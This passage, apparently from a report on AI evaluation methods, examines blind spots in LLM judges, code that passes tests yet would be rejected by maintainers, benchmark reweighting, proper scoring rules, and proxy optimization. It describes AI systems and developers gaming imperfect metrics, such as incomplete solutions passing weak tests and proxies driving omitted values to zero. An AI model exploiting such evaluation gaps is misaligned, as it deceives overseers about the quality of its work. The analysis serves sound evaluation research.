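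Veličković and colleagues disagree with Fang and colleagues about whether averaging is the whole problem. Perplexity also combines how often a model is right with how confident it is. On a yes-or-no task, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has an average log-perplexity of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has 0.70, so perplexity gives the more accurate model a worse score, and changing the token weights would not fix that.

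### Planted errors in front of AI judges

An LLM judge can read the whole output and explain its verdict. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that handle images as well as text still have gaps like MAUVE's. Their benchmark, FOCUS, covers grading written answers about an image and grading images made from a written description. The team chose 600 prompts for the first task and 750 for the second, and used Gemini models to produce good answers and images.

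Gemini models then inserted 40 kinds of errors, such as a wrong color, an object that is not there, or a shadow that points toward the light. People checked every altered output and set aside those whose errors were too obvious or deserved no penalty, which left more than 4,000 cases. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

Each judge worked in three formats. When it scored one output alone, a miss meant giving the damaged output the same score as the good version. When it chose the better of two outputs, a miss meant not preferring the good version. When it scored an output with the good version as a reference, a miss meant giving the damaged output a perfect score. In some runs the judge also had to assess separate aspects, such as accuracy or composition. The table gives the lowest and highest miss rates among the four judges.

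| Format | Errors missed in written answers | Errors missed in images |
|---|---|---|
| One output, overall score | 32.3–44.1% | 46.2–54.8% |
| One output, separate aspects | 24.6–33.3% | 33.0–46.5% |
| Two outputs, overall choice | 13.1–22.8% | 31.5–36.1% |
| Two outputs, separate aspects | 11.6–15.7% | 17.7–25.9% |
| One output with reference | 15.1–21.8% | 21.7–30.0% |

Comparing two outputs works better partly because the difference between them shows the judge where to look for the error, whereas a judge given a single output has to search all of it. In images, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to detect, and clashes of style or unfinished scenes were the easiest. Using more computation for reasoning did not reliably help, and it generally made the results of comparisons worse.

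Judges often changed their scores after harmless edits, so some of their apparent detections of real errors may also be score changes made without good reason. When a judge gave a single written answer one overall score, an edit that deserved no penalty left that score unchanged in only 43% to 50% of cases. When the judge scored separate aspects, more scores could change, and the share left unchanged by harmless edits fell to between 26% and 43%. Part of the improvement from scoring separate aspects may therefore come from these unwarranted changes. In comparisons, judges treated harmless variants as equal only 11% to 35% of the time.

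Gemini was the most reliable judge in comparisons, but its strong results call for some caution because a Gemini model also wrote the good answers and planted the errors. He et al. had found that a small GPT-2 model gave better scores to text from a system built on that same model than to text from systems built on larger versions of GPT-2. A similar effect could have helped Gemini here, although FOCUS does not measure it.

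A judge may also notice an error and give it no weight. Khan and colleagues had another model check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. In some explanations, the judge mentioned a mistake that its score did not reflect. This happened more often when it scored a single output than when it compared two. Counting these cases as detections lowered the miss rate only slightly, so most misses seem to happen before the judge assigns a score, at least for this judge. The team warns that a developer who used such verdicts in training would fail to penalize the same errors.

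Tests on naturally occurring errors offer a check on tests that use planted ones. For *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 machine translations from English into Russian, then measured what share of these errors other evaluators found.

| Evaluator | All marked errors found | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Another professional linguist | 46.8% | 65.3% |
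| Untrained bilingual reviewers, two translations side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% |
| Untrained bilingual reviewers, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% |
| Annotators from a public translation contest | 12.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with an existing prompt (GEMBA-MQM) | 24.6% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with the team's prompt and examples | 51.5% | 74.7% |

Better instructions and examples doubled the share of errors that the same model found, with proportionally slightly fewer false alarms. Much of what an LLM judge misses therefore results from what the evaluator asked it to look for. The human reviewers also found more errors when they saw two translations side by side, which is consistent with the FOCUS results.

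If a second linguist finds fewer than half of the errors that the first one marked, some of the "missed" errors are matters of taste, which limits what one can conclude. Agreement was higher for severe errors, so those figures are more trustworthy. Most of the team works for Yandex, and the last row describes its own system.

### Code that passes its tests

Gaps in software tests are easier to identify because a test suite lists what it checks. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from problems in real software projects, runs tests on each AI-written change and counts the change as correct if the tests pass. Any behavior the tests do not exercise has a weight of zero, as do readability and adherence to the project's conventions unless a test depends on them.

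In March 2026, METR, an organization that measures the capabilities of AI systems, studied how much this leaves out. Four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 problems, and nearly all had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models.

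The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this noise in their decisions, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the score from the tests (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that, even with this allowance, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

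The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on a 68% acceptance rate for human changes, measured on 47 cases. That rate has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. The two reported gaps imply that maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts before adjustment. The adjusted gap would be about 20 points if the true rate for human changes were 61%, and about 27 points if it were 75%, so this uncertainty is unlikely to eliminate the gap. The gap also remained when METR counted a change as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptance.

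For each rejection, the maintainer recorded whether the change failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the test score rose because many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, but the share of changes the maintainers would have accepted barely increased. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the gain was mostly in quality, which the tests do not measure. GPT-5 was notably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

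METR does not present the gap as a limit on what AI systems can do. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after comments, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems that maintainers complained about. The review was also somewhat artificial because the problems were old, the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and they might have recognized some of the human changes. The data cover one benchmark and models released up to late 2025. METR also found signs that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference became small and statistically insignificant when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

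Tests can miss faults in function as well as in style. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, describes tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the figure was 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision. Other tests were too strict and rejected working solutions over details that the task never specified.

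### Low attention and missing information

The judges in FOCUS had the image and the prompt, so they could in principle have found most of the errors they missed. In other evaluations, the judge never receives the material that would reveal the error, such as the cited sources in the office-work test from Artificial Analysis. In both cases the error does not lower the score, but the remedies differ. Better instructions, a side-by-side comparison or a stronger judge can help when the judge overlooks material it has, but they cannot supply material it lacks.

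A reply may recommend a dose that is right for a patient with healthy kidneys but wrong for one whose kidneys are failing. A judge that sees only the reply cannot distinguish the two cases, so it gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one. It may be able to use background knowledge to estimate which case is more common, but not to determine which patient the reply was for.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case from a set of answers whose errors human annotators had marked. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot, but replied that they did not give enough information to say. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply.

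In their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues had three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decide whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims, both with and without access to the document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but this made almost no difference to the scores in either condition.

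Unsurprisingly, a judge cannot check a claim against a document it has not seen. The similar results across the three judges are more informative, because many developers respond to an unreliable judge by choosing a stronger one. However, three models are too few to show that no stronger judge would do better, as the researchers also note.

A judge without the material it needs can still catch most errors, but it may also flag correct text. On sentences from news summaries, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences without seeing the article, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer of the errors. A test that planted errors and counted only detections would have favored the judge without the article, so such a test also needs outputs without planted errors.

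The same design can show why an evaluator misses an error. The operator can add the relevant source and ask the judge again. If the judge now finds the error, it previously lacked the information. If it still misses the error, the likely cause is attention or ability. Kumar and colleagues found this second problem with summaries of long documents, where adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use so much text.

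The additional text has to be relevant. In another set of answers, the judge kept 98% of its detections when it saw only the sentences closest to the claims, about 11% of the source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. An unrelated document of the same length increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

Giving the judge a reference answer had opposite effects on different tasks. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a human-written summary to the article reduced balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge began to flag correct sentences that the human summary did not include. For questions with a single right answer, balanced accuracy was higher when the judge had the correct answer (0.919) than when it had the source (0.852). A list of correct doses could help a judge in the running example if each question has one correct dose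 and the list accounts for the patient's condition.

All three researchers work for a company, Hosho, and the study came out only this month. They wrote down their predictions before the runs, but in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify the dates. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set, and 50 went in the expected direction. Their theory treats a judge as a control mechanism, and most of its quantitative predictions failed. The comparison of judges with and without the document does not depend on that theory, because human labels determine the scores.

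### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Planted errors can reveal only the kinds of weakness that someone thought to test for. He et al. varied where they placed random tokens in the paragraph because they knew that MAUVE used features from the final token. Someone without that knowledge might have damaged only the endings and concluded that the metric was very sensitive. He et al. say that a metric could pass all their tests and still have blind spots, and that artificial errors do not cover real errors well.

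FOCUS has the same limit despite its 40 kinds of error. The team took them from earlier reports of common mistakes, and its reviewers removed planted errors that were too easy to see. The miss rates were measured on that collection, and a judge in use will meet a different mixture of errors. Suppose a judge detects 85% of planted errors, and the planted kinds make up 70% of the errors in real outputs. Even if it detects real errors of those kinds at the same rate, it could detect anywhere from about 60% to 90% of all real errors, depending on how many of the other 30% it catches.

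METR's maintainers worked without a list of planted errors. They could reject a change for a reason that no test author had considered, and many of their objections were of this kind. Such open review takes expert time for every output and finds only what the expert recognizes as a mistake.

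## Weights chosen for importance, and weights that depend on the result

An operator who knows that drug doses matter can close the gap between M and V by using the target weights as score weights. This can also change which system ranks first. Suppose the operator has a second candidate, System B, which makes slightly more mistakes on routine questions than System A but far fewer on drug doses.

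| | Routine questions | Long documents | Drug doses | M (weighted by use) | V (target weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 10% | 40% | 4.9% | 16% |
| System B | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5.45% | 6% |

System A wins by about half a point when the weights are based on use, and System B wins by 10 points with the target weights. Long documents contribute nothing to either margin, because both systems get 10% of them wrong.

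### Whether rare errors deserve more weight

Weighting by use has a reasonable defense. It counts every error once, the operator can read the weights from usage logs, and the system with the lower M makes fewer errors overall. In 10,000 conversations, System A makes 490 errors and System B makes 545. Wrong doses are rare, so giving them 30% of the weight seems to replace a measurement with an opinion.

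But counting every error once assumes that all errors do equal harm, which is also an opinion. In those 10,000 conversations, System B makes 90 more errors than System A on routine questions and gives 35 fewer wrong doses. System B is the better choice if a wrong dose does more than 90/35, or about 2.6, times as much harm as a wrong answer to a routine question. The target weights assume a ratio of 54, which people may well dispute, but few would put it below 2.6. Finding the ratio at which a ranking flips often settles an argument about weights, because people who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on which system is better.

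It also matters how errors are distributed among users. Suppose ten people ask all 100 of the dose questions, ten each. Each person gets an average of four wrong doses from System A and 0.5 from System B. The 90 extra routine errors could affect 90 different people, each of whom loses a few minutes. A weighted average over regions cannot reflect this difference, whatever its weights, because it adds up errors without tracking which user each one affects. To see the difference, the operator would also have to compute error rates per user.

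Usage is also a poor guide to importance if it depends on how well the system works. If half of the people with dose questions stopped using System A after a few bad answers, M would fall from 4.9% to 4.7% even though no answer had improved.

Still, importance weights magnify chance variation in small regions. With about ten dose questions per system, as in a random sample of 1,000 conversations, the standard error of the difference in V between the two systems is about 5 points, half the true difference of 10 points. With 500 dose questions per system, it falls to about 1.2 points. An operator who raises a region's weight should therefore usually raise its inspection share too.

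### How far rankings move with the weights

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) looked for the weights that would change a benchmark's ranking the most. They started from what seems a harmless change, replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. If a share αⱼ of the answers to test j stays intact, model i's score on it changes from sᵢⱼ to

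αⱼsᵢⱼ + (1 − αⱼ)pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the score that any model gets on the randomized questions. That last term is the same for every model, so it cannot affect the order. The models end up ranked by Σⱼ αⱼsᵢⱼ, which is a weighted total with the αⱼ as weights. Searching over amounts of noise is therefore the same as searching over weights.

For the top 100 models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests, the search found weights that reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. One model moved 85 places. Some tests could count a hundred times as much as others. When no test could count more than twice as much as another, the search still reversed 13% of pairs, and one model moved about 45 places. On GLUE, an older collection of similar language tasks, even very unequal weights reversed only 11% of pairs.

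The main difference between the two benchmarks is how much their tests disagree. Across seven benchmarks and three artificial comparisons, Zhang and Hardt found a correlation of 0.96 between the disagreement among a benchmark's tests and the share of pairs that reweighting could reverse. Some relationship is unavoidable, because no choice of weights can change a ranking on which all the tests agree. A stable ranking may therefore mean only that the tests all measure the same thing. Rankings can also change with the subject. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 29.5% of model pairs change order between science and "art and sports".

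A search for the worst case does not show how ordinary disagreements about weights affect rankings. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the second version of the leaderboard, which had six tests and 4,576 models. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the top-ranked model changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the top-ranked model still changed in 12% of draws. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

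Two of the six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so equal weights in effect count one ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the order of fewer than 3% of all pairs of models, but the top model drops to fourth place.

Sha and Zhao also prove that weights can do little for a buyer who needs two abilities that pull in opposite directions. If scores on two tests have a correlation of ρ, the best that any average with positive weights can achieve is a correlation of

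√((1 + ρ)/2)

with both of them. It achieves this with equal weights, and leaning toward one test lowers the correlation with the other. Among 188 well-known models, mathematics and a reasoning test called MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, which puts the limit at 0.42. (The −0.64 is a rank correlation and the formula needs an ordinary one, so the limit is approximate.) Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5, mostly because larger models do better on both tests, and the limit rises to about 0.87. A buyer choosing among models of similar size therefore has more reason to look at the two scores separately.

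Other benchmarks have much steadier rankings. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how 13 models use software tools for financial tasks, averages nine measures. Its ranking barely moved when the researchers dropped each measure in turn, balanced automatic measures against those from LLM judges, or used medians. The top three models stayed the same, and the largest change was equivalent to swapping one of the 78 pairs of models. These were mild changes to the scoring, however, since dropping one of nine equal measures raises the weight of each remaining measure only from 11% to 12.5%.

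*StoreBench* (2026), in which AI agents run an online store, tried a larger change on current models, raising the weight on reliability from 0.2 to 0.4 and reducing the weight on business results from 0.7 to 0.5. The top four and the bottom model kept their places. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped places, with Flash going from a lead of 0.552 to 0.538 to a deficit of 0.608 to 0.619. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models adjust their manner of speaking to a prompt, ranked the same four models at the top under every rule its researchers tried, but they call the order within the top three an artifact of the weights.

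The evidence supports some trust in large differences between models, but very little in which model ranks first. A model that leads a broad index by one point may lead because of weights that nobody would defend in detail. One alternative is to let each user request a set of weights, with each set producing its own ordering of the models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyzes benchmarks of this kind. The operator in the example could then use the target weights and a hospital could use its own, if the benchmark measures the regions they care about.

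### Weights known in advance

The weight of 0.3 for drug doses depends on the subject of the question, which the operator knows before any system answers. A weight of this kind does not change what counts as a good answer to a particular question. Let x stand for everything known beforehand, v(x) for the weight, and S for the penalty that an answer receives. For a given x, the expected weighted penalty is

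E[v(x) S | x] = v(x) E[S | x].

The weight is a constant multiplier, so the same answer minimizes the expected penalty with or without it. A wrong weight of this kind can still lead the operator to choose the wrong system, but it gives no system a reason to answer a question differently. If the weight depends on the outcome or the answer, the operator can no longer factor it out of the expectation, and weighting may change which answer minimizes the expected penalty.

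When some results are missing, the weights in a ranking can depend on the results without anyone noticing. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which compares models using scores in public releases, points out that when related tests share a fixed weight, the actual weights differ between models with different missing scores. Suppose System A's developer does not publish the result for drug doses, and a website averages the available results after rescaling their target weights to add up to 1. System A's error is then (0.5 × 4% + 0.2 × 10%)/0.7, or 5.7%, so it ranks ahead of System B, whose error is 6%.

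In some rankings, the weights also depend on which other models are present. HELM, a collection of language-model tests, ranks models by how often they beat the others. Zhang and Hardt give an invented example in which two models are tied over nine tests. A new model then scores below the second model but above the first on three tests, and does not fall between them on the other six. The second model therefore gains three more wins than the first and takes the lead, although neither model's results have changed. Zhang and Hardt also searched for the most disruptive set of extra models on eleven benchmarks of this type. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of the ranking or more.

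### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts only after something has gone wrong. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. The scientists were later acquitted. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses such cases to introduce a general problem. Evaluators who look only at cases where an extreme event happened reward forecasters who always predict one.

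Suppose an event happens on 10% of days, and no one can tell in advance which days. An honest forecaster says 10% every day, and an alarmist says 100%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Days with the event | Days without it | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
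| Honest (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Alarmist (100%) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The alarmist has a perfect score on the days with the event, but a score ten times as bad as the honest forecaster's over all days. An operator who reviews only conversations that ended in harm makes the same mistake, because an assistant that attached a danger warning to every dose would look perfect.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Multiplying it by a weight that depends on the outcome destroys this property. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome y has density f(y) and reports a distribution R. Let S(R, y) be any proper score for which lower is better, and let w(y) be the evaluator's weight for each outcome. The expected weighted score is

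∫ w(y) f(y) S(R, y) dy = c ∫ g(y) S(R, y) dy,

where c = ∫ w(y) f(y) dy and g(y) = w(y) f(y)/c.

Dividing by c makes g add up to 1, so g is a probability density. The right-hand side is c times the expected score of a forecaster who believes g. Because S is proper, that expected score is lowest when the report is g. So the best report is proportional to w(y)f(y), and it matches the honest belief f only if the weight is the same for every outcome that could occur. Lerch and colleagues credit this result to Gneiting and Ranjan.

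Now suppose the evaluator counts days with the event nine times as heavily as other days. The two kinds of day then have the same total weight, since 9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9, so the best report is 50%. A forecaster who says 50% every day has a better expected weighted score (0.45) than one who honestly says 10% (0.74). If the evaluator instead gave nine times the weight to forecasts for one region of the country, 10% would remain the best report there.

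An evaluator can draw the wrong conclusion from events selected by their outcome, even with no wish to reward anyone. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of judging a demand forecast after a store runs out of strawberries by midday. On days chosen because demand was extremely high, even a well-calibrated forecast will seem too low. A manager who corrected this apparent bias would order too many strawberries on ordinary days.

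### Scores that emphasize extremes and stay proper

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to care most about floods or market crashes. A proper score can emphasize such outcomes if its weights apply to thresholds on the scale of possible outcomes. The usual starting point is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which suits forecasts of a quantity such as rainfall. For each threshold z, it takes the probability R(z) that the forecast gave to an outcome of at most z and computes the Brier score for that event. It then adds up the results over all thresholds. The threshold-weighted version, twCRPS, inserts a weight:

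twCRPS(R, y) = ∫ w(z) (R(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise.

At each threshold, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting honestly. The weight w(z) doesn't depend on the outcome, so it only multiplies that expected score by a constant. A sum of proper scores with fixed, nonnegative weights is also proper, so the forecaster still has no reason to exaggerate.

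Lerch and colleagues compared the three ways of scoring in a simulation. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The perfect forecast used the predictable part correctly, and the uninformed forecast ignored it. The extremist forecast was the perfect one with a large, deliberate upward bias of 2.5 units. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | twCRPS, weight only on high thresholds |
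|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Restricting the evaluation to the largest outcomes makes the extremist forecast look best. The weighted score, which uses every case, puts it far behind. But the perfect and uninformed forecasts are almost equal on the weighted score, which shows how little information the extreme range contains. The reversal in the middle column also depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are. When the predictable part was large enough, the perfect forecast scored best even among extreme outcomes.

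Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data when they tested four models that forecast growth and inflation in the United States from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time had the best CRPS for both, but it did worse than a simple model with fixed parameters when scored only on the most extreme tenth of quarters. These restricted scores also made all four models look better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible. With twCRPS, the rankings were close to the original ones. The extreme tenth contains only about ten quarters, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

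The weight that focuses twCRPS on certain thresholds also creates a blind spot. Suppose the weight is positive only for thresholds above 50 millimeters of rain. One forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 50 millimeters and otherwise predicts a dry day. Another gives the same probabilities for all amounts above 50 millimeters but otherwise predicts 40. The two get identical scores whatever happens, because they have the same R(z) wherever w(z) is positive. Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises gradually with z and never reaches zero.

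Proper weighted scores also need observations in the region they emphasize. If an event with a 1% chance does not occur in the sample, a forecaster who said 0% every time scores better than one who correctly said 1%. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, very high thresholds favored whichever forecast gave extreme outcomes less probability, even when that forecast was wrong. They conclude that weighted scores are rarely much better than unweighted ones at detecting which forecast is better.

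#### When the middle of the range matters

A different problem arises when the region of interest has two edges, as a healthy range of blood sugar does. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three bands of equal width, in which every outcome within a band is equally likely. The true probabilities of the low, middle and high bands are 20%, 40% and 40%. Forecast 1 gives 40%, 40% and 20%, and Forecast 2 gives 20%, 60% and 20%. An evaluator who cares only about the middle band should prefer Forecast 1, which gives that band its true probability.

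The table applies four rules to this example. Each figure is the forecast's expected score minus the score of the true distribution, so a correct forecast should get 0 and a worse one should get a positive figure.

| Rule, focused on the middle band | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score multiplied by the weight | 0 | −0.162 | Forecast 2 |
| Conditional likelihood score | 0 | 0 | Neither |
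| twCRPS | 0.040 | 0.013 | Forecast 2 |
| Censored likelihood score | 0 | 0.081 | Forecast 1 |

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. When multiplied by an outcome weight, it rates Forecast 2 above the truth, because any forecast can improve its score by putting more probability in the middle. The conditional score depends only on how a forecast spreads probability within the band, and both forecasts spread it evenly, so it scores them equally. twCRPS does respond to differences outside the band here, because it depends on how probability is split between the areas below and above the band, and Forecast 1 gets that split wrong.

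The censored score treats everything outside the band as a single outcome. It checks the total probability a forecast gives the band and how that probability is spread within it, but not how the remaining probability is spread outside. De Punder and colleagues prove that censoring works for any strictly proper score, meaning one for which only the true distribution gets the best expected score. After censoring, a forecast gets the best expected score if and only if it is right within the region of interest. When that region is everything on one side of a single threshold, their version of CRPS is the same as twCRPS. In their applications to finance, inflation and temperature, censored scores usually ruled out more candidate forecasts than conditional scores did. This does not contradict Lerch and colleagues, who compared weighted scores with unweighted ones.

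Another repair keeps the conditional score and adds a proper score for whether the outcome falls in the region. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that this is sufficient. In the example, the added score would penalize Forecast 2 for giving 60% instead of 40%. The conditional score can still fail for rare events, because it is undefined if a forecast gives the region zero probability, as Allen (2023) explains in *Weighted scoringRules*. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) extends threshold weighting to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as wind and rain.

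Censoring also helps when part of the outcome is missing from the data. In many medical studies, some patients have not had the event of interest by the end of the study, so researchers know only that it would come later. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) treats all those later times as one outcome and scores forecasts on what the study could observe.

### Selecting cases by the reported value

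A weight can also depend on the answer being checked. Auditors do this deliberately in monetary-unit sampling, where they select individual dollars from a company's records and examine the items containing them. Suppose an auditor selects every 10,000th dollar. An invoice recorded at $50,000 is certain to be selected, while one recorded at $500 has a 5% chance. The auditor will therefore examine a $500 invoice mistakenly recorded as $50,000, but has a 95% chance of missing a $50,000 invoice mistakenly recorded as $500. An invoice recorded as zero can never be selected.

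The method is therefore suited to finding overstated amounts. HighBond's software manual, *Monetary unit sampling*, recommends it for data with no zero-dollar items, few misstatements, and more overstatements than understatements. According to AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*, auditors usually exclude zero and negative balances from the sample and test them separately.

A New Zealand auditing standard, the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530*, requires that every sampling unit in the population have a chance of selection. When the units are dollars, a sample can meet this requirement and still have no chance of including a debt recorded at zero, however large the sample is. An American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, distinguishes the risk that comes from sampling from the risk of choosing a procedure unsuited to its purpose, which remains even if the auditor examines every item. To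 find debts missing from the records, an auditor has to start from another source, such as payments made after the end of the year.

Checking only the outputs in which an AI system has low confidence creates the same kind of gap. Suppose System A gives each answer a confidence level, and the operator's staff review the 1,000 least confident of 10,000 answers. They find and correct 400 errors. The other 9,000 answers have an error rate of only 1%, but that still means 90 errors that nobody sees. The review finds 82% of the 490 errors, which is an efficient use of the staff's time.

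But the review may have missed the errors that matter most. A system that confuses a single dose with a daily total may do so with full confidence, because nothing in the question lowers its confidence. If all 40 wrong doses are among the 90 unseen errors and the other 50 are on routine questions, the review lowers M from 4.9% to 0.9%, while V falls only from 16% to about 12%.

Confidence is still useful for organizing a review. Lerch and colleagues consider it sound to group forecasts by what they predicted, because the results within each group should match the prediction. For instance, answers given with 99% confidence should be wrong about 1% of the time. An operator can check this only by examining some answers from every group, including the most confident.

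A random check of 300 of the 9,000 unreviewed answers would find three errors on average. Each would represent 30 errors in the whole group, giving the correct estimate of 90. That estimate is rough, because three errors in 300 is compatible with anything from about 20 to 260 among the 9,000. The check also has a 5% chance of finding no errors and a 26% chance of including none of the 40 wrong doses. To learn about wrong doses, the operator would have to draw a separate random sample of dose questions, regardless of the system's confidence in its answers.

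## What changes when a system is trained or selected on the score

So far the operator has only measured System A. Its developer can also use M as a target, by training the system to lower M or by releasing whichever version has the lowest M. Suppose a retrained version gets 3% of routine questions wrong instead of 4%, but 80% of drug doses wrong instead of 40%. M falls from 4.9% to 4.4%, while V rises from 16% to 27.5%. A developer who chooses by M will release this version, because with these weights a 1-point drop in the error rate on routine questions offsets a rise of up to 90 points in the error rate on drug doses.

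In this case, effort has shifted from a region that barely affects the score to one that matters to it. Optimization can also make a correctly weighted score unreliable by moving the system's outputs toward cases that the evaluator overrates.

### Effort moves to what counts

Economists have studied the same shift of effort in pay contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills.

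In their model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer gains B(t₁, t₂) but can measure only t₁, with some noise. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus α for each unit of the measured result. If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best α is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly. C₁₂ describes how effort on one task affects the cost of extra effort on the other. If work on basic skills makes work on higher-order thinking harder, C₁₂ is positive and the best α is smaller than it would be for unrelated tasks, possibly negative. If it makes that work easier, C₁₂ is negative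 and the best α is larger.

The best bonus can also be zero. Suppose a client can measure whether a home contractor finishes on time, but not how carefully he works. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the burden of the work on the contractor depends only on his total effort, that he will do some work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if he takes no care. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, would then lead him to put all his effort into speed. With a fixed fee, he is willing to divide his effort as the client asks.

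This model fits the developers of an AI system better than the system itself. A team whose standing depends on M has limited time and computing power, and what it uses on routine questions cannot go to drug doses. The closest equivalent of a fixed fee is a score that people read but do not use for training or bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. The operator could similarly send dose questions to a separate system whose developers are not responsible for M.

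*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how far the neglect can go if optimization continues without limit. In its model, the state of the world is a set of attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives an AI system a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing the proxy's value. If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and increase the proxy again.

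Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. For illustration, suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, the other two start at 6.8, and no value can fall below zero. Total utility, the sum of the four, is then 17.6. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, utility rises to a peak of 20, where all four values are 5. It then drops to 14.1, where revenue and engagement are 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1, so the designers cannot tell from it when utility starts to fall.

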